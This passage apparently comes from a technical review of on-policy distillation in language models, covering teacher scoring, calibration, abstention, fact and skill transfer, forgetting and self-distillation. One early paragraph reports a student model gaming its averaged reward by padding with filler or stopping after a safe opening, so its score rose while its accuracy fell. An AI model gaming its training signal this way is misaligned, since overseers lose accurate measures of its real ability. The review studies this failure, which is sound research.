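The researchers partly corrected this by training the teacher, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, with reinforcement learning. They rewarded it for right answers and for writing text to which a much smaller model assigns high probability. On MMLU-Pro, the share of prompts on which the teacher preferred wrong-answer text fell from 48% to 37%. Its student reached 55% accuracy, compared with 46% for ordinary on-policy distillation with reverse KL. A teacher that reasons more like the student may be better at judging the student's text.

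Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, found a similar problem during training. They measured what they call informativeness:

informativeness = mean score per token in correct rollouts − mean score per token in incorrect rollouts

Positive informativeness means that the teacher's scores favor correct work. The student was a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model learning mathematics, and the four teachers had 1.7 or 4 billion parameters, with or without extra reinforcement learning. The most capable teacher, the 4-billion-parameter model with extra reinforcement learning, had negative informativeness, and its student stayed near 2% on the AIME 2025 competition. The 1.7-billion-parameter teacher with the same kind of training had informativeness that started negative and later became positive. This teacher produced the best student of the four.

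Averaging scores over a rollout creates another problem, because the student can raise its average by changing the rollout's length. In one of Wang and colleagues' runs, the student diluted its penalties with filler until it reached the maximum length. In another, it learned to write a safe opening such as "We are given the problem" and then stop. The average score rose in both runs while accuracy fell.

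The same averaging can make a justified refusal look worse than a wrong answer. Suppose a wrong biography of 32 tokens has a total score of −3.2, and a four-token "I don't know" has a total of −2.3. The refusal has the better total, but the wrong answer has the better average, −0.1 per token against about −0.6. Gu and colleagues found that plain totals are also biased, in favor of short replies.

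Wang and colleagues stabilized training by capping extreme token scores or compressing them on a logarithmic scale. This stopped the student from exploiting length in their mathematics experiments. On factual questions, limiting the scores might also weaken a useful signal, because the largest penalties may fall on wrong names that the student states confidently.

### Calibration in distilled students

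Gu and colleagues made the earliest direct comparison of calibration in 2023. They distilled a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA teacher into 7-billion-parameter students and tested them on two classification tasks. In SST2, the model classifies a sentence from a film review as positive or negative, and in BoolQ, it answers yes-or-no questions. They measured the model's confidence as the probability it gave to the label word.

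| Model | SST2 accuracy | SST2 ECE | BoolQ accuracy | BoolQ ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 93.0% | 0.025 | 74.5% | 0.356 |
| Teacher's probabilities on human text | 84.7% | 0.191 | 63.5% | 0.682 |
| Teacher's own text | 66.5% | 0.243 | 62.8% | 0.681 |
| MiniLLM | 89.7% | 0.099 | 67.8% | 0.502 |

MiniLLM had the lowest calibration error of the three students on both tasks, though its error was still higher than the teacher's. This result can't show that training on its own text made the difference, because MiniLLM also used reverse KL while the other students used forward KL. Gu and colleagues attribute the lower error to reverse KL.

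The BoolQ figures also include underconfidence. If a model were overconfident in every bin, its ECE would equal its mean confidence minus its accuracy, which can't exceed 1 minus its accuracy. For MiniLLM, that limit is 0.322, but its ECE is 0.502. All four models exceed their limits, so each must have been underconfident on some of its answers. It's therefore hard to infer from MiniLLM's lower ECE that it was less likely to be confidently wrong. None of the models had the option of declining to answer.

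*How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* examined whether students keep the variety in their teacher's answers. It trained ten DistilGPT2 students on biomedical questions, using one response per question sampled from a larger GPT-2 teacher. The students' responses varied noticeably less than the teacher's. The paper attributes this to training on a single response per question, which teaches a student one of the teacher's possible answers instead of the whole range.

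Another experiment in the same paper gave a different result. The researchers trained 20 students from the same starting weights on the same teacher responses, then drew 20 answers from each model. The students' answers varied slightly more than the teacher's, though the paper calls the difference negligible. In simple classification tasks, such as recognizing handwritten digits, the students' entropy also stayed close to the teacher's. Off-policy distillation can therefore cause narrowing, but does not always do so.

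Showing the student more teacher responses made its answers somewhat more similar to the correct ones. The researchers measured similarity by using a model to turn each text into a list of numbers, then comparing the lists. Similarity rose from 0.319 with one response per question to 0.353 with five. It reached 0.365 both when they averaged the teacher's responses into one target and when they combined the teacher's and student's estimates, giving more weight to whichever varied less.

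That last method takes the student's uncertainty into account, but it treats consistent answers as reliable. A student that named the same wrong town every time would have no variance, so its estimate would get the most weight. The paper measured how much answers varied in wording and content, not whether the students knew when they were wrong. All its students were small by current standards, and none was trained on text it had generated.

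*Distillation Traps and Guards* hypothesizes that overconfidence itself passes from teacher to student, but the evidence for this is weaker. It comes from students whose teachers the researchers had deliberately made hard to learn from. One such student's majority answer on SuperGPQA was right only 4.5% of the time, although at least one of its 16 attempts was right 38.8% of the time. The gap between those figures shows only that the student's answers varied between attempts, and uncertainty could equally explain that. Random guessing among ten options would produce at least one right answer in 16 attempts about 81% of the time. The researchers didn't measure either model's stated confidence in this analysis, so it can't show that the student inherited overconfidence.

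Lin and colleagues identify a related gap in research on agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps. Suppose a monitor is built to predict, from a partly finished task, whether the teacher will succeed. If the teacher succeeds 90% of the time after finding a certain archive page, the monitor learns to predict 90%. If the student succeeds only 50% of the time from the same point, the monitor overestimates the student's chance of success by 40 percentage points. Their review calls the largest such error on the student's own work the calibration-transfer gap.

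The gap can grow because the student gets into situations the teacher would have avoided, or because it is less able than the teacher to finish from the same situation. On-policy distillation trains the student in the situations it reaches, which might reduce the first kind of error but wouldn't necessarily help with the second. Lin and colleagues report that the literature they reviewed, which had a core of 120 papers, has not tested whether on-policy distillation narrows the gap.

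### Abstention when the answer is missing from a passage

*Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision* (Hou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests abstention directly on SQuAD2.0, in which a model reads a passage and either answers a question from it or says that the passage doesn't contain the answer. A Qwen3 student with 1.7 billion parameters had a 4-billion-parameter teacher, and a Llama student with 3 billion had an 8-billion-parameter teacher. All the students trained on their own text, so the comparison isolates the effect of the scoring method. The table shows how often each model correctly abstained.

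| Model or training method | Qwen3 | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 55.7% | 46.2% |
| Teacher | 62.3% | 69.5% |
| OPD with forward KL | 69.9% | 68.2% |
| OPD with reverse KL | 63.1% | 68.7% |
| OPD with a symmetric blend of the two | 68.3% | 70.6% |
| Contrastive OPD | 71.6% | 73.0% |

On-policy distillation can teach abstention when the teacher abstains in the right places. Accuracy over all questions rose too, so the students weren't refusing everything. With forward KL, for example, the Qwen3 student's exact-match accuracy rose from 60.1% to 71.4%.

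The training treated each rollout as fixed, like the immediate-token column of the toy model. With reverse KL, both students finished within one percentage point of their teacher's abstention rate, as that column predicts. But with forward KL, the Qwen3 student's abstention rate was 7.5 points above its teacher's, which the toy model doesn't predict. The choice of training questions may explain this. Hou and colleagues kept only questions that the teacher got right at least once in eight attempts and that a weaker model never got right, so the teacher probably abstained more reliably on these questions than on the test as a whole.

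SQuAD2.0 is also an easier setting for the teacher's scores than the botanist question, because teacher and student read the same passage and both should decline if it doesn't contain the answer. When each has to answer from its own weights, the right response can differ between them. The experiment didn't include students trained on the teacher's text, so it can't show whether on-policy training teaches abstention better than off-policy training.

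The contrastive method had the best results in the table. It encourages a token if a strong teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does and a weak teacher gives it a lower one, and discourages the token if the order is reversed. The weak teachers abstained on only 31% of the unanswerable questions for Qwen3 and 9% for Llama, so comparing them with the strong teachers usually favored abstention.

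For the botanist question, the same rule could have the opposite effect. Suppose the weak teacher doesn't know the town and rightly declines to answer 50% of the time, while the student declines 20% of the time and the strong teacher 2%. The method would treat "I don't know" as a flaw of weaker models and train the student to say it less.

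## Does the student gain new facts, and does it keep the old ones?

A student that learned the botanist's birthplace from its teacher could answer the question instead of declining it. In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, Yixuan Tang and Yi Yang tested how well on-policy distillation teaches facts. The student models learned to combine what they already knew in new ways, but they picked up few new facts when trained with reverse KL.

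### Separating facts from skills

Tang and Yang invented facts because ordinary questions call for both recall and reasoning, and nobody knows everything a pre-trained model has read. Each fact is a table that assigns a random digit to every pair of digits, so a model can't work out one entry from the others. To combine two four-digit numbers, the model looks up the pair of first digits, then the pair of second digits, and so on. With table 3, for example, 1234 and 5678 give 9025. The prompt names the table but doesn't show it.

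The skill is keeping track of intermediate results. In a chain such as ((a ∘ b) ∘ c) ∘ d, where ∘ means looking up two numbers in a table, each step uses the previous result. In a tree such as (a ∘ b) ∘ (c ∘ d), the model has to finish one half, keep the result while it works on the other, and then combine the two. The tests had seven steps.

Tang and Yang created four students by teaching models with 0.6 to 7 billion parameters 20 tables and how to solve chains. The students had not learned five other tables and could solve almost no trees. Tang and Yang then made three teachers for each student by training copies of it further. One learned the five new tables, one learned to solve trees, and one learned both. A fourth teacher, an unchanged copy of the student, served as a control. Each teacher was the same size as its student, so a lack of capacity can't explain a student's failure to learn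 the new facts.

The students then wrote answers to 20,000 prompts, three times each, and training minimized reverse KL over the full vocabulary. The table gives averages over the four models. Its first two rows are for students of the teacher that knew the new tables, and the last row is for students of the teacher that could solve trees.

| Test | Before OPD | After OPD | After OPD, right at least once in 32 attempts |
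|---|---|---|---|
| One step with a new table | 0.03% | 13.1% | 15.7% |
| Seven-step chain of new tables | 0% | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| Trees of shapes that neither model had trained on | 0.7% | 79.1% | 88.1% |

The 13.1% understates what the students learned, because an answer counts only if all four digits are right. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 10.95%. If its errors on the four digits were independent, it got about 58% of individual digits right, compared with 10% for guessing. In one example, it wrote 0135 when the right answer was 8135. So reverse KL taught it a good part of the new tables, but not nearly enough to reliably get every lookup in a chain right.

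### The divergence decides how many facts transfer

Tang and Yang then varied the author of the text and the divergence separately, using the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. These are the scores on single steps with a new table:

| Training text and divergence | Qwen3-4B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Student's text, reverse KL | 10.95% | 32.95% |
| Student's text, forward KL | 54.10% | 94.10% |
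| Teacher's text, forward KL | 54.05% | 93.00% |

Changing the divergence raised the scores by 43 and 61 percentage points. With forward KL, changing who wrote the text shifted them by at most about one point.

Who wrote the training text mattered somewhat more for trees. Under both divergences, students that trained on their own text gave higher probability to correct worked solutions, and their accuracy was higher in three of the four comparisons. Tang and Yang conclude that the student's own text is what transfers the skill. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one training run per setting, but it fits the theory of exposure bias, since a student working through a tree has many chances to make a mistake and then continue from it.

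They also tried three blends of the two divergences on the Qwen model, always with the student's own text.

| Objective | New tables | Trees of unfamiliar shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 10.9% | 76.8% |
| Forward KL | 54.1% | 76.4% |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each model with the average of the two | 9.1% | 70.6% |
| Reverse KL, plus forward KL where the teacher is unsure | 13.7% | 78.7% |
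| ToDi, which weights the two divergences separately for each token in the vocabulary | 64.3% | 86.4% |

The entropy-aware method of Jin and colleagues (fourth row) probably helped so little because a teacher that has learned a fact predicts it with low entropy, so the method adds almost no forward KL at the positions where the student has to learn the fact. ToDi did best on both tests, so a developer doesn't have to give up skills to transfer facts.

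### Why reverse KL is slow to teach a missing fact

The gradients that Piskorz and colleagues derived show how this can happen. Suppose the student gives the right token a probability of 0.0001 and the teacher gives it 0.95, and the two models divide the rest among the other tokens in the same proportions. The gradients for the right token's logit are then

Forward KL: 0.0001 − 0.95 = −0.95

Reverse KL: 0.0001 × (log [0.0001 ÷ 0.95] − 2.99) = 0.0001 × (−12.15) = −0.0012

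The gradient that raises the correct token's probability is about 780 times as large under forward KL as under reverse KL, because the reverse-KL gradient is multiplied by the student's tiny probability for that token.

Developers who score only the token the student wrote have a further problem. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, give the update for this case:

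Push on the token the student wrote = score × (1 − student's probability for it)

Push on any other token = −score × student's probability for that token

In the example, a wrong token scores −3.0, which raises the right token's logit by 3.0 × 0.0001 = 0.0003. If the student writes the right token, the score is +9.2 and the logit rises by 9.2. The average increase is still 0.0012, but three quarters of it comes from the right token, which the student writes once in 10,000 rollouts. A run with a few rollouts per question will usually not include one where that happens.

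Tang and Yang explain their own result in the same way, saying that a student incurs almost no penalty for leaving out an answer to which it gives negligible probability. But their tables have only ten possible digits, and the size of the effect depends heavily on where the student starts:

| Student's probability for the right token | Forward-KL push ÷ reverse-KL push |
|---|---|
| 0.0001, as in the example | 780 |
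| 0.0056, for a student that is 95% sure of one wrong digit | 17 |
| 0.10, for a student that guesses evenly among ten digits | 1.8 |

A student that guesses evenly gets nearly as strong a gradient from reverse KL as from forward KL, which may be why the students learned part of the tables. They were still spreading their probability over several digits when they stopped improving, so a vanishing gradient can't fully explain why they stopped. The learning rate may also be a reason, since all the runs used the same one and Piskorz and colleagues found reverse KL much more sensitive to it than forward KL. The vanishing-gradient explanation applies better to names, dates and places, where the right answer is one of thousands.

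### Wrong answers in perfect format

To test real facts, Tang and Yang collected 809 questions about things that became public in 2026, after their 4-billion-parameter Qwen student was trained. They fine-tuned a copy of the student on the answers until it answered 84.55% correctly, then used it as the teacher. The student wrote its own answers to the same questions and trained on the teacher's scores for them, but its accuracy fell from 11.25% to 9.64%. When the teacher was instead a copy trained on worked solutions to competition mathematics, the student's accuracy on 201 new problems rose from 17.4% to 23.9%, which closed about a quarter of the gap to that teacher. These experiments used only reverse KL, so nobody has shown that forward KL would have taught the student the 2026 facts.

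Failing to learn a fact doesn't teach a student that it lacks the fact. In the chains of new tables, the students went through every step in the right order, passed each result to the next step and ended with a properly marked answer, but the values were wrong. The teacher had shown them how a model that knows the tables writes, and they copied that way of writing without learning the values.

Tang and Yang didn't measure how often the students declined to answer. In the table tests, they counted any reply without a four-digit answer as wrong, and their accuracy figures for the news questions don't separate invented answers from refusals. The students' probabilities were spread out at the positions that depended on a missing fact, which may have been a sign that the answer was unreliable, but a person who read "0135" couldn't have seen those probabilities.

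### Does on-policy distillation add abilities or sharpen old ones?

Researchers also disagree about whether OPD gives a student new abilities in mathematics. Qwen's developers took the small rise in the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts as a sign that it does. Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling*, repeated the test with eight student-teacher pairs and up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Single-attempt accuracy rose in all eight pairs. With the maximum number of attempts, the share of problems solved at least once fell by 2.5 to 7.9 points in three of the four mathematics pairs. It rose in the fourth, in both programming pairs and in both factual-question pairs.

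Accuracy can rise on one attempt and fall over many because the two measures depend on different problems. If a student solves a problem with probability p, its chance of solving that problem at least once in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. Suppose OPD raises p from 50% to 70% on one problem and lowers it from 0.5% to 0.01% on another. Average accuracy on one attempt rises from 25% to 35%. Before training, the student was almost certain to solve both problems at least once in 1,024 attempts. After training, its chance of solving the second was 10%, so the average fell from nearly 100% to 55%.

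The factual results seem to pose only a weak challenge to Tang and Yang. The share of questions answered correctly at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 29% to about 38%, but one right answer in 1,024 is poor evidence of knowledge. Accuracy on a single attempt rose only from 9.5% to 10.5% with one teacher and 10.7% with the other. The training questions came from two datasets and most of the test questions from others, so the teacher had little chance to supply the specific facts in the test. The students more likely got better at retrieving or guessing facts.

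The choice of teacher also matters. Ge and colleagues developed a score that compares how strongly two possible teachers prefer the student's right answers to its wrong ones. It correctly predicted which teacher would produce the better student in 148 of 177 comparisons. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, argue that a teacher must offer something the student hasn't already learned. In their experiments, a larger teacher from the same training pipeline as the student helped little, while one that had further reinforcement learning helped much more. They call what such a teacher adds "new knowledge", but they mean mathematical skill, not facts.

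Li and colleagues also tested which tokens the students learn from. At each position, they trained only on tokens that were among the 16 most likely in both models. This worked nearly as well as training on all 16 of the student's tokens. The shared tokens already held 97–99% of the probability in both models. If OPD mostly moves probability among tokens that both models favor, it can make a student reliable if the student already gives the right town some probability, but it can do little if the student gives that town almost none.

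Ding and Zhang ask whether the student needs the teacher at all. They examined how teachers scored the final answers in math solutions by a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen student. A 4-billion-parameter teacher penalized 20% of the right answers and rewarded 41% of the wrong ones. A 235-billion-parameter teacher penalized nearly all the answers, right or wrong. Yet students trained only on solutions with such misleading scores improved about as much as students trained only on the other solutions.

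They then removed the teacher and gave the same fixed penalty to the 20% of tokens to which the student had assigned the lowest probability. The student's mathematics scores rose about as much as with OPD. When they made the penalty larger at positions where the student's predictions were uncertain, accuracy on AIME'24 reached 50%, compared with 35% for OPD. A constant penalty contains no information about mathematics, so these gains must have come from abilities the student already had.

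The finding about misleading scores is weaker than it sounds. As in the ice-cube example, a wrong final answer can follow naturally from the reasoning before it, and the useful penalties may fall on that earlier reasoning. The student was also unusual because Qwen's developers had trained it to reason at length, and Ding and Zhang switched that mode off. Its answers grew to about 12,000 tokens during training, so the penalty may have brought back the long reasoning it had already learned.

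*Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (Fang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) supports part of their argument. It compared the log probabilities that a teacher and student assigned to different kinds of token in mathematics solutions. The average difference was 3.5 times as large for wording and formatting as for numbers, operators and other mathematical content. Much of the training in ordinary OPD therefore goes into copying the teacher's style. In the paper's alternative, the size of each update depends on how much the student's own earlier training had changed its preference for that token, and the teacher is used only to check whether the change was in the right direction. This beat OPD by 7.8 to 10.4 points on average in five pairs of models.

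All of these results concern mathematics, in models already trained heavily on it. The tree experiment is a cleaner test of whether OPD can add a skill, because the student had almost no existing skill to improve. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen student solved only 1.45% of trees at least once in 32 attempts per tree. OPD can therefore teach a new skill that the teacher has, although much of its benefit in mathematics may come from making existing skills more reliable. A better reasoning score doesn't mean that the student knows more facts in either case.

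### Learning facts from a teacher that reads the article

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) reports that OPD teaches facts very well. The study used a form of self-distillation in which the student answers a question from its own weights, and the teacher is the same model with the source article and a worked answer in its prompt. The facts came from Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had never seen. GPT-5 wrote questions about the articles, and the researchers also asked indirect questions, such as which countries had needed international aid that year.

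| Training | All details right | Indirect questions right |
|---|---|---|
| More pre-training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| On-policy self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| No training, with the right article in the prompt | 91% | 100% |

When the teacher saw the article but not the worked answer, the student got 75% of answers fully right.

The 89% result is hard to reconcile with the news experiment, in which the student learned nothing. The choice of divergence could explain the difference, but Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues don't make clear which one they used. In the main text, they derive their method from reverse KL, then write that forward KL worked best in practice. In an appendix, they write that all the main experiments used a reverse-KL calculation. If the student learned the facts through forward KL, the two studies agree.

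Other differences could matter too. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues updated all of the model's weights, while Tang and Yang trained small add-on matrices (LoRA adapters) at a low learning rate, at least in their experiments with tables. The disaster questions also covered a few events repeatedly, because GPT-5 wrote about 100 questions for each article, while the news questions covered a wide range of topics. A student trained on dozens of questions about the same earthquake has many chances to give the earthquake's name some probability, which reverse KL can then increase.

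The student can also pick up habits that make sense only for the teacher. Some students began answers with phrases like "Based on the text" when the prompt contained no such text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss suppressed this.

### Learning new facts without losing old behavior

A model can lose some of its earlier abilities even when it successfully learns something new, as in the experiments where fine-tuning on unknown facts lowered accuracy on known ones. Thinking Machines had this problem with its company assistant. At each stage, it measured how well the model knew the documents and how well it followed instructions.

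| Model | Questions about company documents | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Fine-tuned on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Fine-tuned on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same, followed by OPD | 41% | 83% |

The student learned the facts through fine-tuning, and OPD then repaired its behavior. In this last step, the teacher was the original Qwen3-8B and the prompts were ordinary chat requests unrelated to the company. The student's knowledge of the documents still rose by five points. The teacher can't have supplied those facts, since it answered only 18% of the questions itself. The student presumably got better at using what it had already stored.

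This division of labor is sensible, but it can cause problems for abstention. An earlier version of a model is a poor guide to what the model now knows, even if it is a good guide to how the model should follow instructions. If the chat prompts had included questions about the company, the old model would have favored guesses or refusals that no longer suited a student that had read the documents.

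The developers tried gentler ways to prevent the damage. Mixing chat data into the fine-tuning helped, but no mixture preserved the original instruction-following score. With LoRA adapters, which limit how far the model can change, the model learned less and still forgot. In a separate test, they fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on text it had generated, and its ability to follow instructions still fell. They attribute this to each batch differing slightly from the model's true probabilities, so that the first updates shift the model a little and the stored text no longer matches what it would generate. They credit OPD's success to combining fresh text from the current student with a fixed teacher.

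### Own samples, the objective or a short distance

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, credit the student's own samples. They trained Llama and Qwen models on one task at a time and measured how much accuracy fell on the others. Fine-tuning used correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and reinforcement learning used the student's own answers. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama student, the results in percentage points were:

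| Task in training | Fine-tuning: gain | Fine-tuning: loss elsewhere | Reinforcement learning: gain | Reinforcement learning: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Countdown arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

The losses are averages over tests of reasoning, knowledge and safety, so a loss of 38.5 points doesn't mean the model forgot more than a third of its facts. Part of the loss may come from the model refusing fewer harmful requests.

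Reinforcement learning differs from fine-tuning in several ways, and Chen and colleagues removed these differences one by one. Most of the models forgot just as little without the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training with a simpler algorithm, which doesn't compare each answer with others to the same question, led to less learning but also little forgetting. They then used ordinary fine-tuning on the student's own correct answers. The student still forgot a great deal when all the answers came from its original version, but it forgot little or nothing when it wrote new ones at the start of every pass through the data.

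That last experiment is the best evidence that fresh samples help on their own, because it used the ordinary fine-tuning loss. The paper's theoretical explanation is less clear on this point. It uses a simulation of a model with one peak of probability for old knowledge and another for the new task. Reverse KL moves the new peak and leaves the old one in place, while forward KL takes probability from the old peak to cover the new target. But the samples came from the model for reverse KL and from the target for forward KL, so the simulation changed both the objective and the source of the samples. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes the paper's findings to the difference between the two objectives.

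Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that forgetting depends on how far the model ends up from where it started, measured by the KL divergence between the old and new models on the new task. Training a model on its own samples reduces forgetting because it can only reweight answers the model already gives some probability, which tends to keep the new model close to the old one.

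The researchers tested this on a small image classifier that had to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an image of an even digit, so many different sets of labels were correct. A curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the classifier forgot about another task, which used pictures of clothing, whichever training method they used. For language models, the figure was 71%. The researchers then worked out which correct labels would change the classifier least and used them for ordinary fine-tuning. The classifier forgot less this way than with reinforcement learning, even though it hadn't produced any of the labels itself.

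They also fine-tuned a fresh model on the output of one that had gone through reinforcement learning, which amounts to off-policy distillation. The fresh model kept as much of its old ability as the teacher did. A developer could therefore help a student keep its old abilities by choosing a teacher whose answers are close to what the student would have written. That usually rules out a much larger model with different training. However, Chen and colleagues report that the link between KL divergence and forgetting did not always hold in their experiments.

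Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues draw on both ideas. Their teacher was closer to the original model than a fine-tuned model was, with a KL divergence of 0.68 compared with 1.26. They also credit the student's own samples, because on a tool-use task the student learned less from text written by the same teacher than from text it wrote itself. When they trained one model on three skills in turn, it kept the earlier skills with self-distillation, but with fine-tuning it lost each skill as training on the next began. They tested for forgetting of general knowledge as well as reasoning, but reported results only for models trained on skills, so it is unknown whether the model that learned about the new disasters lost any old facts.

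A theoretical paper, *Learning without Overwriting* (2026), suggests that old abilities are most at risk where they conflict with the new task. In its model, fine-tuning drives the probability of old correct reasoning toward zero in those cases and leaves the rest intact, while self-distillation preserves the student's ability to produce its earlier correct answers. None of these studies tested whether a model still declined the questions it should after training, and calibration can get worse during continued training even when accuracy doesn't.

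Training a student on its own text does not protect an ability that the teacher lacks. Li and colleagues took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had improved at mathematics through reinforcement learning, and ran on-policy distillation with the model's own earlier version as the teacher. The student lost almost exactly what it had gained. It fell to the same level with a 7-billion-parameter teacher from the same family, even though that teacher scored slightly higher than the student. A student that had learned to decline questions about obscure botanists could likewise lose that habit if its next teacher always gave an answer.

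## What happens to confidence and expressed doubt when the teacher is shown the answer?

In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model as the student, but with extra material in its prompt, such as a worked solution that the student will not have when deployed. Researchers call this material privileged context. Self-distillation does not require a second model, but the student learns from a version of itself that has evidence it lacks, which can affect how confident the student sounds.

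### One model with two prompts

Much of the research uses one of three methods, which differ mainly in what the teacher reads.

| Method | What the teacher reads besides the question |
|---|---|
| Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which taught a model about the 2025 disasters | A demonstration of a good answer |
| Self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO) | A correct answer from the student's recent attempts, or feedback such as a compiler's error message |
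| On-policy self-distillation (OPSD) | A worked solution from the training data |

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, introduced OPSD. The student writes an answer from the question alone, and training reduces

Σₜ D(model(question, solution, prefixₜ) ‖ model(question, prefixₜ))

where both terms are next-token probabilities from the same model. The teacher's prompt gives the problem and a reference solution, then asks for a fresh solution, but as in ordinary OPD the teacher only scores the student's text.

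On competition mathematics, OPSD matched group relative policy optimization (GRPO) with 8 to 12 times fewer generated tokens, partly because its rollouts were limited to 1,024 tokens, compared with 16,384 for GRPO. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that rewards each answer by comparing it with other answers to the same question.

The student writes every prefix, so it trains on the kind of text it will have to continue when deployed. But the target at each position comes from a teacher that has seen the solution. If the teacher's prompt says that a botanist came from Graz, the teacher will probably give hesitant words a low probability, even though the student has good reason to hesitate.

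### Three propositions about lost uncertainty

*The Illusion of Certainty* formalizes this problem. Let X be the question, Z the privileged context and A the written answer. Let R be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The student's success rate is μ(X) = P(R = 1 | X), and the success rate given the context is μ_T(X, Z) = P(R = 1 | X, Z).

**The student can't recover the teacher's confidence.** If Z contains information about R that X doesn't, no function of X alone always equals μ_T. The best prediction under squared error is μ(X), which leaves an average error of

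E[Var(μ_T(X, Z) | X)] > 0

**Privileged context lowers entropy.** On average,

entropy(A | X, Z) = entropy(A | X) − I(A; Z | X)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much the context reveals about the answer. A student that gives one town 40%, another 10% and fifty others 1% each has an entropy of 2.9. A teacher that has read the town's name has an entropy near zero, and reverse KL penalizes the student for spreading its probability more widely.

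**Helpful contexts make the target too optimistic.** Developers choose contexts that lead to right answers, so over those contexts

E[μ_T(X, Z) − μ(X)] > 0

If the model is right 10% of the time as the student, without the answer, and 98% of the time as the teacher, with the answer in its prompt, then a confidence level that is accurate for the teacher is 88 percentage points too high for the student.

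These results don't prove that training makes a student overconfident. The first suggests that the student could become calibrated, because the best prediction it can make is its own success rate. The teacher also reads the student's answer before scoring the stated confidence. Suppose the teacher compares the student's town with the one in its prompt, and gives the word "sure" a probability of 99% after a right town and 1% after a wrong one. A student that is right 10% of the time and can't tell when would learn to write "sure" about 11% of the time with forward KL and 2% with reverse KL. The student becomes overconfident if the teacher favors high confidence whatever the student answered.

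Some of the teacher's confidence may come from the wording of its prompt rather than from knowing the answer. In the paper's SDFT example, the demonstration in the teacher's prompt ends with "Confidence: 1.0", which the teacher can copy. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) rescored fixed student text with different contexts in ten models and also found that the teacher's scores reflect everything in its prompt.

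### Confidence rose, but accuracy rose more

*The Illusion of Certainty* tested Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on multiple-choice chemistry questions and on choosing the right software tool for a user's request. After each answer, the models stated a confidence between 0 and 1. The table gives mean confidence and, in brackets, the overconfidence gap in percentage points.

| Model and task | Before training | SDFT | SDPO |
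|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, chemistry | 89.7% (58.7) | 97.2% (48.1) | 93.5% (12.9) |
| Qwen3-8B, tools | 97.1% (32.4) | 99.6% (32.0) | 97.3% (31.1) |
| Olmo-3-7B, chemistry | 83.1% (49.3) | 88.2% (43.0) | 94.9% (31.9) |
| Olmo-3-7B, tools | 91.1% (36.7) | 98.1% (30.5) | 98.5% (30.5) |

In the paper's table, confidence rose in all eight comparisons, but accuracy rose more, so the gap between them narrowed each time. With SDFT on chemistry, for example, Qwen's confidence rose by 7.5 points and its accuracy by 18.1 points, from 31.0% to 49.1%. Calibration error and the Brier score also improved in every comparison. These results contradict the paper's headline claim that on-policy distillation makes overconfidence worse, and its statement that the gap widened.

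The claim has more support when the test differs from the training. The researchers also tested SDFT students that had trained only on the other task. Their gaps were wider than before training in all four cases, by 8 points for Olmo on chemistry and by less than one point in the other three. Training may therefore make a student more confident on all questions but more accurate only on the kind it practiced.

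Even where the gap narrowed, the students expressed high confidence in their wrong answers. Qwen's gap on chemistry after SDFT was 48.1 points, and it got 50.9% of the questions wrong. Even if it stated 100% confidence in every right answer, its stated confidence in wrong answers must have averaged at least 94% (48.1 ÷ 50.9). The same calculation for the tool task gives an average of at least 98%.

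To test whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, the researchers used strict pairwise ranking, the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one. It resembles AUROC but gives no credit for ties, so a student that always says 100% scores 0 instead of 0.5. SDFT lowered Qwen's score on the tool task from 0.396 to 0.085, mostly because nearly all its answers tied near 100%. The score fell in two of the eight comparisons and rose in the other six.

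The privileged teacher may not be the main cause of the remaining overconfidence. GRPO has no such teacher, yet its students had a higher calibration error than SDPO's in three of four comparisons. The main experiments had no off-policy student, so they can't show whether training on the student's own text made its confidence better or worse.

The researchers also found overconfidence in most of the twelve large models they tested on chemistry, and called the pattern a "Scaling Law of Miscalibration". Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, was right 72% of the time with a mean confidence of 99.7%. But Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy and mean confidence were both 83.8%, and GPT-5.2 was slightly underconfident. Since the developers don't disclose their full training methods, this comparison can't show that distillation caused the overconfidence.

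### Replacing the stated confidence

The paper's remedy, calibration-aware on-policy distillation (CaOPD), keeps the teacher's guidance on the answer but takes the confidence target from the student:

1. The student answers a question eight times without privileged context, and a checker marks the answers.
2. The share of right answers becomes the target confidence.
3. The student writes another answer. The software replaces the confidence at the end of it, and the confidence in the teacher's prompt, with the target.
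4. Training reduces reverse KL on the edited text.

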